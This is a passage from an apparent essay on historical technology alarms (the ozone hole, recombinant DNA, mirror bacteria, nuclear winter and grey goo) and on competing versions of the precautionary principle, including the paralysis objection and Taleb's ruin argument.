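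Two months later, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985) that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably. By 1984 the ozone layer over their station at Halley Bay was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Scientists had expected a global loss of about 1 percent per decade. The models behind that figure often described a single column of air at 30 degrees north. Farman and his co-authors complained that people accepted the results by default as estimates for the whole world.

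The models also left out chemical reactions on surfaces. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally held in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone and react very slowly as gases. In the Antarctic winter, however, the stratosphere is cold enough for clouds to form, and on the cloud particles these compounds react quickly and release chlorine in a form that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine starts destroying ozone. Farman and his co-authors had correctly blamed chlorine and extreme cold, but they proposed different reactions. Papers pointing to the clouds appeared in June 1986, according to NJIT.

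Many scientists still preferred a meteorological explanation. Susan Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica in August 1986 and announced at its end that the team suspected a chemical cause. Critics published their objections in November. The most persuasive evidence came in September 1987, when measurements from a research aircraft showed that chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the cycle above) rose steeply where ozone fell.

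Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before the results of those flights had been announced. The United States had proposed cutting CFCs by 95 percent but retreated to 50 percent, roughly the cut the treaty required by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) note in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that plans for a phase-out were older than the discovery. They think the discovery mainly helped the public and politicians to accept the cuts.

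Later research has supported the decision to act. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) describes man-made substances as the primary cause of the hole. In a 2009 simulation, Paul Newman and colleagues estimated that if CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. That loss is four times the highest forecast in the table, though those forecasts assumed much less growth in production.

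Recovery is slow, and the size of the hole in any one year is a poor measure of it. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because the polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the cold air, was unusually strong. It reached 10.5 million square miles, but a NASA ozone researcher estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000 (quoted in The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, an international assessment in 2022 projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066.

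One assumption behind the treaty has also proved wrong. The treaty exempted CFCs and similar substances that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals, because experts expected production to decline and only about 0.5 percent to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study that found this use had grown by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 percent was escaping. At current rates, the leaks could delay ozone recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

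### Did NASA's software discard the ozone hole?

According to a popular story, NASA's satellites saw the ozone hole first, but a computer was programmed to ignore readings outside the expected range. Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* teaches this version to students and asks what advice they would give the scientists.

The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace the story and published a reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). McPeters wrote that the software flagged suspicious readings for checking and never deleted them. It flagged anything below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, because nobody had reliably reported such a low value before 1983. He blamed the myth on a colleague who had answered a question on a television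 programme but had not worked on the data.

Data processing was running about nine months late, so the satellite team did not see the readings for October 1983 until the middle of 1984. The number of marked readings had jumped. The team checked for an instrument fault by comparing its results with those of a ground station at the South Pole. The station had reported a normal 300 units, but this was wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. The satellite gave normal values everywhere outside the polar vortex, which made a faulty sensor harder to believe, as RealClimate (2017) notes. Correct South Pole data for October 1984 confirmed the low readings. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, and Farman's paper appeared between the submission and the conference.

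Lambright's history is less favourable to NASA. In his account, the scientists told Watson that they had assumed the anomalies were errors, and they never answered a letter from Farman. Bhartia and McPeters worked on the data themselves and have an interest in correcting the story, but they can cite a conference summary submitted before Farman published and a published retraction of the South Pole data. They also report that a letter Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin sent in October 1983 went to a different NASA centre, which replied but apparently never passed the question to the satellite team.

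So the software did not discard the data showing the hole. Expectations still delayed the discovery, because the scientists doubted the readings on the basis of the models and demanded confirmation, and their one independent check was faulty. A second, reliable ground station would have solved that problem, whereas changing the software would not. Halley Bay had such a station, but its data did not go to the international archive that NASA used.

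### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing what is called recombinant DNA, and to put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

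In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The scientists gave no probability of harm, because nobody had the data to calculate one, and they admitted that their concern rested on judgements of potential risk. As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause.

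About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. They agreed to let most of the work resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger. Laboratories would use physical barriers and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The most dangerous experiments would stay on hold. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment.

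Critics thought the rules too permissive. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned that "you cannot recall a new form of life". The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months. Other scientists, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, thought the rules excessive.

The evidence soon favoured the second group. In 1977, infectious disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ, because it had lost several traits needed to live in the gut and cause illness. The same year, biologists discovered that animal genes usually contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria would rarely make a working animal protein by accident.

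Researchers at the National Institutes of Health also tested the fear directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and feeding the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected. Some preparations did cause infection when injected, and two critics objected in *Nature* that officials had made the results sound more reassuring than they were. Still, the DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself, so putting it into bacteria had made it less dangerous.

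The National Institutes of Health relaxed the guidelines in stages from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. Berg wrote in 2008 that researchers had since done countless experiments without a reported public health hazard. That record is strong evidence for the safety of routine laboratory work, but weaker evidence for the safety of deliberately changing dangerous germs. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals.

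The pause was a minor setback compared with the possible harm. It lasted about seven months, and the delayed work could then resume unchanged. The guidelines were more disruptive because they held back some research on tumour viruses for several years, but they gave scientists time to do the studies that justified relaxing them.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists issued a similar warning about mirror bacteria in December 2024. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and all known life uses the same form of its main ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody had made one, and the 38 scientists who published the warning in *Science* thought it would take at least another decade. Some of them had previously hoped to make one.

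The scientists feared that immune systems, which recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other organisms that keep bacteria in check might also fail to control it. In the worst case, it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread without any natural limit. A technical report of about 300 pages set out the argument. The scientists recommended that nobody try to create such organisms, and that funders not support attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would be safe. They did not object to research on individual mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs.

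Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Asilomar, Paris and Manchester in 2025. Much of the debate was about where a restriction should begin, since work on mirror molecules can serve several purposes. The biochemist Ting Zhu, who studies these molecules, argued in *Nature* that a complete mirror organism was still remote and that broad limits could block valuable research. His argument is compatible with a narrow ban on making the organism. The discussions produced no binding international agreement that year.

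The warning resembles the letter of 1974, but researchers cannot settle it in the same way. In the 1970s they could test weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories and relax the rules as results came in. An equivalent test now would require making mirror bacteria, which the warning is meant to prevent. Researchers can study parts of the argument, such as how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, but reassuring results on those parts may not show that the bacteria would be safe. However, a pause should sacrifice less now than in 1974, because no laboratory depends on mirror bacteria and most of the expected benefits come from the molecules alone.

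### Nuclear winter

For decades, studies of nuclear war focused on blast, radiation and fallout. A 1975 report by the National Academy of Sciences also considered dust and damage to the ozone layer but overlooked the smoke from burning cities. Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke in 1982.

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues, known as TTAPS from their initials, published the first detailed estimates in *Science*. They calculated that smoke from a 5,000-megaton war would block most sunlight and cool continental interiors to between −15 and −25°C, even in summer. They also found that an attack of only 100 megatons could have a similar effect if it burned enough cities. Their model, like the early ozone models, represented a single column of air. It left out the heat supplied by oceans and the winds that carry it, and TTAPS warned that the real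 cooling could be about 30 percent smaller inland and 70 percent smaller near coasts.

Three-dimensional models soon predicted milder cooling. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986 that summer temperatures would fall by about 10°C on average, usually for weeks instead of months. They gave the original apocalyptic conclusions a "vanishingly low level of probability", and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider still considered this cooling dangerous, because a cold spell of that size during the growing season could destroy harvests. An international study had concluded in 1985 that famine might kill more people than the explosions.

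Confidence in the theory fell again in 1991. Sagan had warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt agriculture across much of Asia, but the smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere, and its effects were mostly regional. The oil fires were a poor test of how smoke from a burning city would behave, though, because many separate fires do not produce the powerful updraught of one huge fire.

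In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues repeated the calculations with a modern climate model. They assumed that a war between the United States and Russia would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and found that the world would cool by an average of 7 to 8°C and still be about 4°C colder after ten years. A second study considered a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. It assumed 5 million tonnes of soot and found that cooling would peak at about 1.25°C.

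These models produced longer-lasting effects mainly because they extended much higher into the atmosphere. Sunlight heats black soot, which warms the surrounding air and makes it rise, carrying the soot with it. Once the soot is far above the clouds, rain cannot wash it out. The models of the 1980s did not extend high enough to simulate this rise fully, and computers were too slow to simulate many years. Observations of wildfire smoke have since confirmed part of this mechanism. After large fires in western Canada in 2017, satellite measurements showed smoke rising from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months.

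In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues combined the climate results with models of crops and fisheries. They estimated that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The first estimate is for a larger war than the one studied in 2007, and both estimates depend on how much trade and diets would adjust.

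The main dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. A simple estimate multiplies four quantities:

soot aloft = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that becomes soot × share of the soot that escapes rain.

If each of the four factors multiplied together could be half or double its best estimate, the highest result would be 256 times the lowest. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a city fire and applied the result to the war with 100 bombs. They found that the fires would produce 3.7 million tonnes of soot but lift only about 0.2 million high enough to last, too little to cool the world noticeably. Robock and his colleagues replied that the simulated district, based on a suburb of Atlanta, contained much less fuel than a dense city and so never developed a firestorm.

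A 2020 study at the Livermore laboratory helps explain the disagreement. When the simulated fires had plenty of fuel, the smoke rose high and the cooling was substantial, although it ended sooner than Robock had found. When they had little fuel, most of the smoke stayed low and the climate hardly changed. Bombing burned 69 Japanese cities in 1945, but those fires don't resolve the disagreement either. They probably produced about half a million tonnes of soot, and any cooling was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weather records.

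In 2025 the US National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a study that Congress had requested. The committee traced the effects from explosions through fires and smoke to climate and food supplies. It found large gaps in knowledge, particularly about what would burn and how much smoke would rise, and called for better data and systematic comparisons between models. It gave no single forecast of how severe the effects would be. A United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war is due to report in 2027.

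It is hard to say what governments did in response. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the research had encouraged him to pursue disarmament, and the world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 weapons in 1986 to about 12,000. But governments had many other reasons to reduce it. The remaining weapons could still start enough fires for the dispute over soot to matter.

### Self-replicating nanomachines

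K. Eric Drexler described a future technology in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that would build objects atom by atom. Its basic tool would be the assembler, a machine the size of a large molecule. To make useful amounts of anything, assemblers would first have to make copies of themselves. If each copy took 1,000 seconds, one machine would become

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion machines

after 36 doublings, or ten hours. Drexler calculated that in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they did not run out of materials first. He warned that machines able to live on ordinary organic matter could outcompete bacteria and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People called this scenario "grey goo".

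The idea reached a much larger audience through *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay Bill Joy published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He argued that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics were especially dangerous because their products might copy themselves, and because small groups could use these technologies without large factories or rare materials. He proposed that society give up research into the most dangerous parts of these fields.

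Governments did not follow his advice. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, issued voluntary guidelines against machines that could replicate in the natural environment. The United States greatly increased its spending on nanotechnology, most of it for new materials and electronics unrelated to assemblers.

Scientists questioned both the speed and the feasibility of the scenario. In 2000, Robert Freitas examined how fast such machines could consume living things if they existed. Breaking down and rebuilding matter releases heat, which would make fast replicators detectable. He estimated that replicators slow enough to add only about 4°C to global temperatures would need around 20 months, which might leave time to respond. The chemist Richard Smalley denied that assemblers could work at all, arguing that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place individual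 atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes in living cells already build molecules precisely. Biology supports that reply but does not show that anyone could build a general-purpose assembler.

Drexler later revised the warning. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing does not require free-living replicators. A desktop factory could use molecular tools fixed in place, supplied with purified chemicals and controlled by a computer. It could make parts for another factory but, like a printer, could not run wild. A free-living replicator would also have to find and process raw materials, move around and carry its own instructions. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that grey goo would not arise by accident and would be difficult to build on purpose. They were more concerned about ordinary weapons that such factories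 might produce cheaply in large numbers.

Phoenix and Drexler showed that manufacturers would have no reason to take one route to disaster. They did not prove that a malicious person never could, and they said that deliberate misuse might eventually need regulation. Two decades later, nobody has built either the factory or the replicator. In 2006, the National Research Council could not determine how far the proposed manufacturing methods might go, because too little experimental work existed.

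### How the four compare

For a danger from a future technology, the probability of disaster is

P(disaster) = P(the technology arrives) × P(disaster | it arrives).

Recombinant DNA technology arrived, and tests and long experience greatly reduced the estimated chance that it would cause a disaster. With nanomachines, most of the reassurance comes from the low chance that the technology will arrive at all. Phoenix and Drexler also lowered the estimated chance of an accident if it does, but only by argument. Someone who later saw real progress towards assemblers would therefore have to reconsider the fear, much like Carlsmith's passengers when they fail to see the sign that rules out a waterfall. A biologist who hears of another routine gene-splicing experiment has no similar reason to reconsider.

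Nuclear weapons and CFCs already existed, so the disagreement was about how the atmosphere would respond. Early models of both threats described a single column of air and left out important processes. Adding oceans and winds made the predicted nuclear winter milder, while adding the upper atmosphere made it last longer. Adding reactions on clouds made the predicted ozone loss much worse. So a planner who knows that a model is too simple does not know whether a better one will predict more harm or less. The ozone dispute ended when measurements showed which chemistry was at work, but the dispute over soot may continue for a long time because the decisive measurement would require a nuclear war.

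The histories also show that judgments of an alarm depend heavily on when they are made. In 1984, ozone over Antarctica was already a third below its old level, yet the worry about ozone seemed to be fading as scientists studied it. The forecast loss had dropped from 16.5 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and research was still under way. Two years later, concern about nuclear winter seemed to be fading in the same way.

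These four cases can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms because their mix of outcomes depends on which cases were chosen, as with the lists of failed predictions. Even a random sample of four would be nearly useless for this. If one alarm in such a sample had proved worse than predicted, the true share of alarms that do so could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 81 percent.

It is not clear that there are four alarms. The ozone story includes separate warnings about airliners, spray cans and the Space Shuttle, whose exhaust contains chlorine. The feared fleet of airliners never flew, so that warning went untested. The warning about nanomachines is also untested. Counting the three ozone warnings separately gives a different share of true alarms than counting them as one.

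## The precautionary principle and its limits

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action before the science is settled. The 1975 recommendation to ban CFCs in most spray cans and the 2024 warning about mirror bacteria both called for such action. Many treaties and laws contain a version of the principle, and France added it to its constitution in 2005. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, the versions differ in how much evidence they require and how strongly they oblige governments to act.

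### Three versions

Each version of the precautionary principle sets out the harm that triggers it, the evidence it needs, and the action it permits or requires. The table compares Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), the statement in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), and the guidelines in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000).

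| Version | Harm | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Governments may not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some links between cause and effect may remain unproven | Someone should take precautions, and the proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof |
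| European Commission, 2000 | Dangerous effects that may breach the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Anything from research to a ban, in proportion and open to review |

Principle 15 removes only one excuse for delay, so a government could obey it and still do nothing, for example because every available measure costs too much. The 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others who met at Wingspread wrote a much stronger rule. They dropped both the word "serious" and the cost test, so a literal reader could apply the rule to a chemical that might give a few people a rash.

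The European Commission wants officials to begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. They may act on the views of a credible minority of scientists. They must also weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and treat the risk much as they treat similar risks that scientists understand better. They may legitimately decide to do nothing. In an early example of this approach, the European Court of Justice upheld a ban on British beef exports in 1998 over "mad cow disease", holding that the authorities did not have to wait until the danger to people was fully apparent.

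### The paralysis objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2003 that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option. Suppose a rule prohibits any step that might cause serious harm until someone proves the step safe. The rule blocks a new technology that might cause a disaster, but it also blocks a ban on that technology, because the ban might cause serious harm by keeping a remedy from people who need it. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, gives the examples of research on new pathogens, which might help to stop the next pandemic or might start it, and AI, which might find cures for the worst diseases or destroy humanity.

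Sunstein thinks people miss the contradiction because they notice only some of the risks. They fear vivid dangers, mind losses more than missed gains, and tend to believe nature is benign.

Strong versions of the principle also ignore how unlikely a harm is. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives over ten years but has a 0.001 percent chance of a serious long-term harm that the trials missed. Even if that harm would kill a million people, the expected toll is 10 deaths, but a regulator who looks only at the worst outcome has to reject the drug.

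The objection works against a literal reading of the Wingspread wording, but not against Principle 15 or the Commission's version. Principle 15 only rules out using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, and the Commission's version requires officials to examine the consequences of both acting and not acting. These versions avoid the contradiction by leaving more to judgement, so two ministers could follow all of the Commission's guidelines and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

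### Attempts to repair the strong version

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts the principle to cases where maximin makes sense. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he takes three conditions from John Rawls and adds a fourth:

- the decision-makers have no probabilities, or have good reason to distrust the ones they have;
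- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The heart drug fails this test because there is a usable probability and the lives it would save matter a great deal. A ban on making mirror bacteria comes much closer to passing. Nobody has a trustworthy probability of disaster, most of the expected benefits come from individual mirror molecules rather than whole bacteria, and the worst outcome would be intolerable. Researchers have tested only parts of the biology that determines whether that outcome is realistic.

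*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's rule captures what people find reasonable about precaution. It uses several navigation practices as counterexamples and argues that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. This is a fair criticism of the claim to have found the core of the principle, but Gardiner's conditions can still help in cases that meet them.

Phillips-Robins disputes the first condition. He calls deep uncertainty an incoherent idea in practical policymaking, because officials have to choose and every choice implies a bet on the probabilities. But a choice reveals very little about those probabilities. If an official refuses to spend $5 million to prevent a $100 million loss, we learn only that the official puts the probability of the loss below 5 percent, which could mean 4 percent or one in a billion. That range is too wide for a cost-benefit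 analysis of any other option.

The first condition may also matter less than Gardiner assumed. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk justifies the principle better than aversion to unknown probabilities does. A risk-averse person could give extra weight to the worst outcome even when its probability is known.

Sunstein proposed his own rule, the anti-catastrophe principle, in *Laws of Fear* (2005). When regulators cannot assign probabilities and some outcomes would be catastrophic, they should lean towards the option that avoids the worst of them. They must still consider the cost, and they should not take a precaution that itself creates a catastrophic risk.

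Daniel Steel proposes a formal test for precautions in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires them to be proportional, which for him means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also forbid it. Efficiency means that planners should prefer the less costly of the consistent precautions.

Suppose a version of the precautionary principle forbids any action for which there is a scientifically credible mechanism for catastrophe. It would forbid unlimited greenhouse gas emissions but could recommend a gradually rising carbon tax without contradiction, because nobody has described a credible way for the tax to cause a catastrophe. If there are credible ways for both pathogen research and a ban on it to cause a catastrophe, the principle forbids both, and a regulator has to look for something narrower,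 such as allowing the work only in the most secure laboratories.

Steel's test therefore prevents paralysis when the evidence for danger is clearly better on one side. Its results depend heavily on the standard of evidence, since a lower standard lets in more dangers on both sides.

### Ruin and repeated exposure

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a strong version of the principle, but only for ruin, meaning irreversible harm to a whole system, such as human extinction. For harm that stays local, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They believe scientists can often tell whether harm could spread through a whole system, even without knowing exactly what would go wrong.

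Their main argument concerns repetition. Suppose each exposure to a danger has a probability p of causing ruin, and the exposures are independent. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of ruin is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of ruin per exposure | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures | 10,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
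| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Someone who accepts a 0.1 percent chance of ruin because it is small has the same reason to accept it again, and after 1,000 rounds the chance of ruin is about 63 percent. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. They also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, which raises the same difficulties as Weitzman's infinite expected loss.

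Ruin becomes inevitable only if exposures continue without limit and the risk does not shrink fast enough. If each exposure were half as dangerous as the one before, starting from 0.1 percent, the total chance of ruin could never exceed 0.2 percent. If each exposure carried a constant one-in-a-million risk, 10,000 exposures would give about a 1 percent chance of ruin.

The formula is still useful for setting a limit on a series of risks. To keep the total chance of ruin below 1 percent over 1,000 exposures, a planner has to keep the chance from each exposure below about 1 in 100,000. A committee that approved each exposure separately could easily miss this.

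Taleb and colleagues also argue that doubt about a model calls for more caution. Suppose a model predicts an effect of 6 units with a standard deviation of 1, and irreversible damage begins at 10. Under a normal curve, the chance of reaching 10 is about 0.003 percent. If the standard deviation is really 2, the chance is 2.3 percent, more than 700 times higher, even though the prediction is still 6. This is a good answer to the claim that a model is too unreliable to justify precautions, but it assumes that the prediction lies on the safe side of the danger point and that holding back is safe.

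### Genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues apply their rule to genetically modified crops and would restrict them severely. Modified plants can breed with wild ones, and nobody could undo the mixing. Farmers also plant the same varieties over huge areas. In 2014, modified varieties accounted for almost 90 percent of American corn and 94 percent of soybeans. They argue that traditional breeding changes plants slowly and locally, so harmful changes tend to die out before they spread. They would leave small-scale nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis, because scientists have studied its dangers extensively and an accident would do mostly local harm.

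The Parrott Lab, a crop genetics group at the University of Georgia, denies that the crops threaten the whole world. In its summary of the feared sequence, modified genes make a crop so desirable that farmers everywhere plant it, a new disease destroys it, and humanity starves. The group objects that this ignores biological constraints. Its summary leaves out the paper's concerns about health and wild plants, but the paper never explains in detail how a modified crop would lead to ruin.

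In *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014), Taleb and his co-authors told another critic that they had not attempted a statistical analysis based on biological experiments. The original paper compares the problem to roulette, where a gambler who wants to know the odds does not ask a carpenter. But a probabilist can calculate those odds only after someone has counted the slots on the wheel. Whether a modified crop could cause global ruin is a biological question, and it must be answered before the formula can produce a result.

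The Southern corn leaf blight of 1970 gives some support to each side. Conventional breeders had given most American corn the same inherited weakness, and the disease destroyed about 15 percent of the national crop. Uniform planting turned one mistake into a widespread loss, as Taleb and his co-authors fear. But the loss was far from ruin, farmers could switch to other seed, and the problem arose without genetic engineering.

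In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the genetically modified crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Such a finding rules out common harms more reliably than very rare ones, so the remaining dispute is mostly about very rare harms.

Nature's record is weaker evidence than Taleb and colleagues suggest. They argue that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations, since otherwise we would not be here. But this record is subject to the selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom described, because we could only observe a planet that had survived, however unlikely its survival was.

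The 63 percent figure also depends on the risk of each use being independent of the others. Suppose instead that a technology has a 90 percent chance of being harmless and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and that each use of a dangerous technology has a 1 percent chance of causing ruin. The risk of the first use is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of ruin over 1,000 uses is only about 10 percent, because a harmless technology will not cause ruin however often it is used.

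Safe use is also evidence in this example. If we ignore the selection effect, 300 uses without ruin would lower the chance that the technology is dangerous from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent. Taleb and his co-authors compare this kind of reassurance to judging Russian roulette safe because nobody died last time. They are right that a safe record is weak evidence against very small risks, as the years of safe operation at the Large Hadron Collider showed, but a long one is stronger evidence against larger risks.

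Refusing a technology may also carry a risk of ruin. Suppose civilisation faces a 0.2 percent chance of ruin each year, and a new technology would reduce that to 0.05 percent while adding 0.1 percent of its own. Over 1,000 years, the chance of ruin would be about 86 percent without the technology and 78 percent with it. If ruin is infinitely bad, both choices are infinitely bad in expectation, so the planner still has to compare the probabilities.

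Defenders of genetically modified crops usually claim that refusing them would cause famine. Taleb and colleagues call this deceitful and liken it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad policy, and estimate that the corn the United States turns into ethanol could feed two-thirds of a billion people. Their reply is reasonable if there are other ways to reduce hunger, but it would not work for a technology that offered the only protection against another catastrophe. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that a system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Building such a system and going without one both risk ruin, and the precautionary principle cannot be used to choose between them without an estimate of each risk.

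### How plausible a catastrophe must be

In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson examined a version of the principle in which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. He objected that the remedy might also cause a catastrophe. Sharp cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, for instance, could conceivably wreck economies and lead to nuclear war, so the rule would both require and forbid the cuts. Manson compared this version to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A standard reply to the wager is that another possible god might punish that belief.

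Manson's argument defeats any rule that requires precautions against a catastrophe merely because it is possible. It has much less force against a rule that also requires evidence, because it is easy to invent a catastrophe that the precautions might cause but usually hard to find evidence for one. For CFCs, chemists had measured reactions that destroy ozone, and nobody had comparable evidence that giving up spray cans would endanger the world.

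Martin Peterson raised a different objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He proved that a rule preferring whichever option is less likely to have a fatal outcome conflicts with other conditions that reasonable decisions should meet. One of them is that a better chance of other good results can outweigh a small enough rise in the chance of a fatal outcome, as when people accept the risk of a fatal crash to drive to a concert.

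Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in 2017 that Peterson had misdescribed the principle, and that some harms may not be comparable with ordinary benefits in this way. The conflict does arise for a rule that gives absolute priority to avoiding one outcome, as the ruin argument does, but not for every version of the principle. Carter and Peterson say that the principle, interpreted as a decision rule, states when action is rationally mandatory. Principle 15 mandates no particular action, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

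A defender of the ruin argument could reject Peterson's condition where extinction is at stake, but would then have to refuse any benefit, however large, that came with a one in 10²⁰ chance of ruin. Taleb and his co-authors avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, so they too need a threshold for plausibility.

Phillips-Robins argues that any such threshold reintroduces probabilities. A regulator might accept a 0.01 percent chance of an accident at a nuclear plant but reject a 0.001 percent chance that a new pathogen escapes. He says a regulator who can set these thresholds might as well use the numbers in a cost-benefit analysis.

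He also describes a problem for any fixed cutoff. A 99.999 percent chance of saving a million lives is clearly better than saving one life for certain. A slightly lower chance of saving many more people is better still, and repeating this step eventually leads to a tiny chance of saving an enormous number. Anyone who rejects that final gamble has to say at which step the next option stopped being an improvement, and a fixed cutoff provides no reason for choosing one step over another.

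Most defenders of the principle set the threshold for applying it by describing the evidence required instead of giving a number. The European Commission requires reasonable grounds for concern, Gardiner requires realistic outcomes, and Steel's version in the climate example requires a scientifically credible mechanism. These descriptions avoid false precision but leave room for disagreement. For example, physicists described a mechanism by which a strangelet could destroy the Earth, but found strong theoretical reasons to think the process would never start. A threshold that requires only a mechanism would include strangelets, while one that requires evidence that each step can happen would exclude grey goo and, at least for now, strangelets.

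The evidence required to justify a precaution should depend on the stakes. Under the cost-loss rule, the required credence falls as the possible loss grows or the precaution becomes less burdensome. A ban on making mirror bacteria would sacrifice little, so fairly weak evidence can justify it. Giving up every modified crop would sacrifice much more and needs a stronger case. The European Environment Agency likewise wants the required strength of evidence to vary from case to case. It points out that regulators acted promptly on three chemicals after only four to seven reported cases of very rare cancers or reduced sperm counts. Those few cases were strong evidence because they were so unusual, but nobody can wait for the first few cases of a danger that could cause extinction.

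Any plausibility test will also miss events that nobody has imagined. In 1974 nobody could have described the reactions on polar clouds that later produced the ozone hole. The early restrictions on CFCs were meant to prevent a smaller danger and happened to reduce this one too, but planners cannot count on such luck.

### When an upper bound can serve as a planning limit

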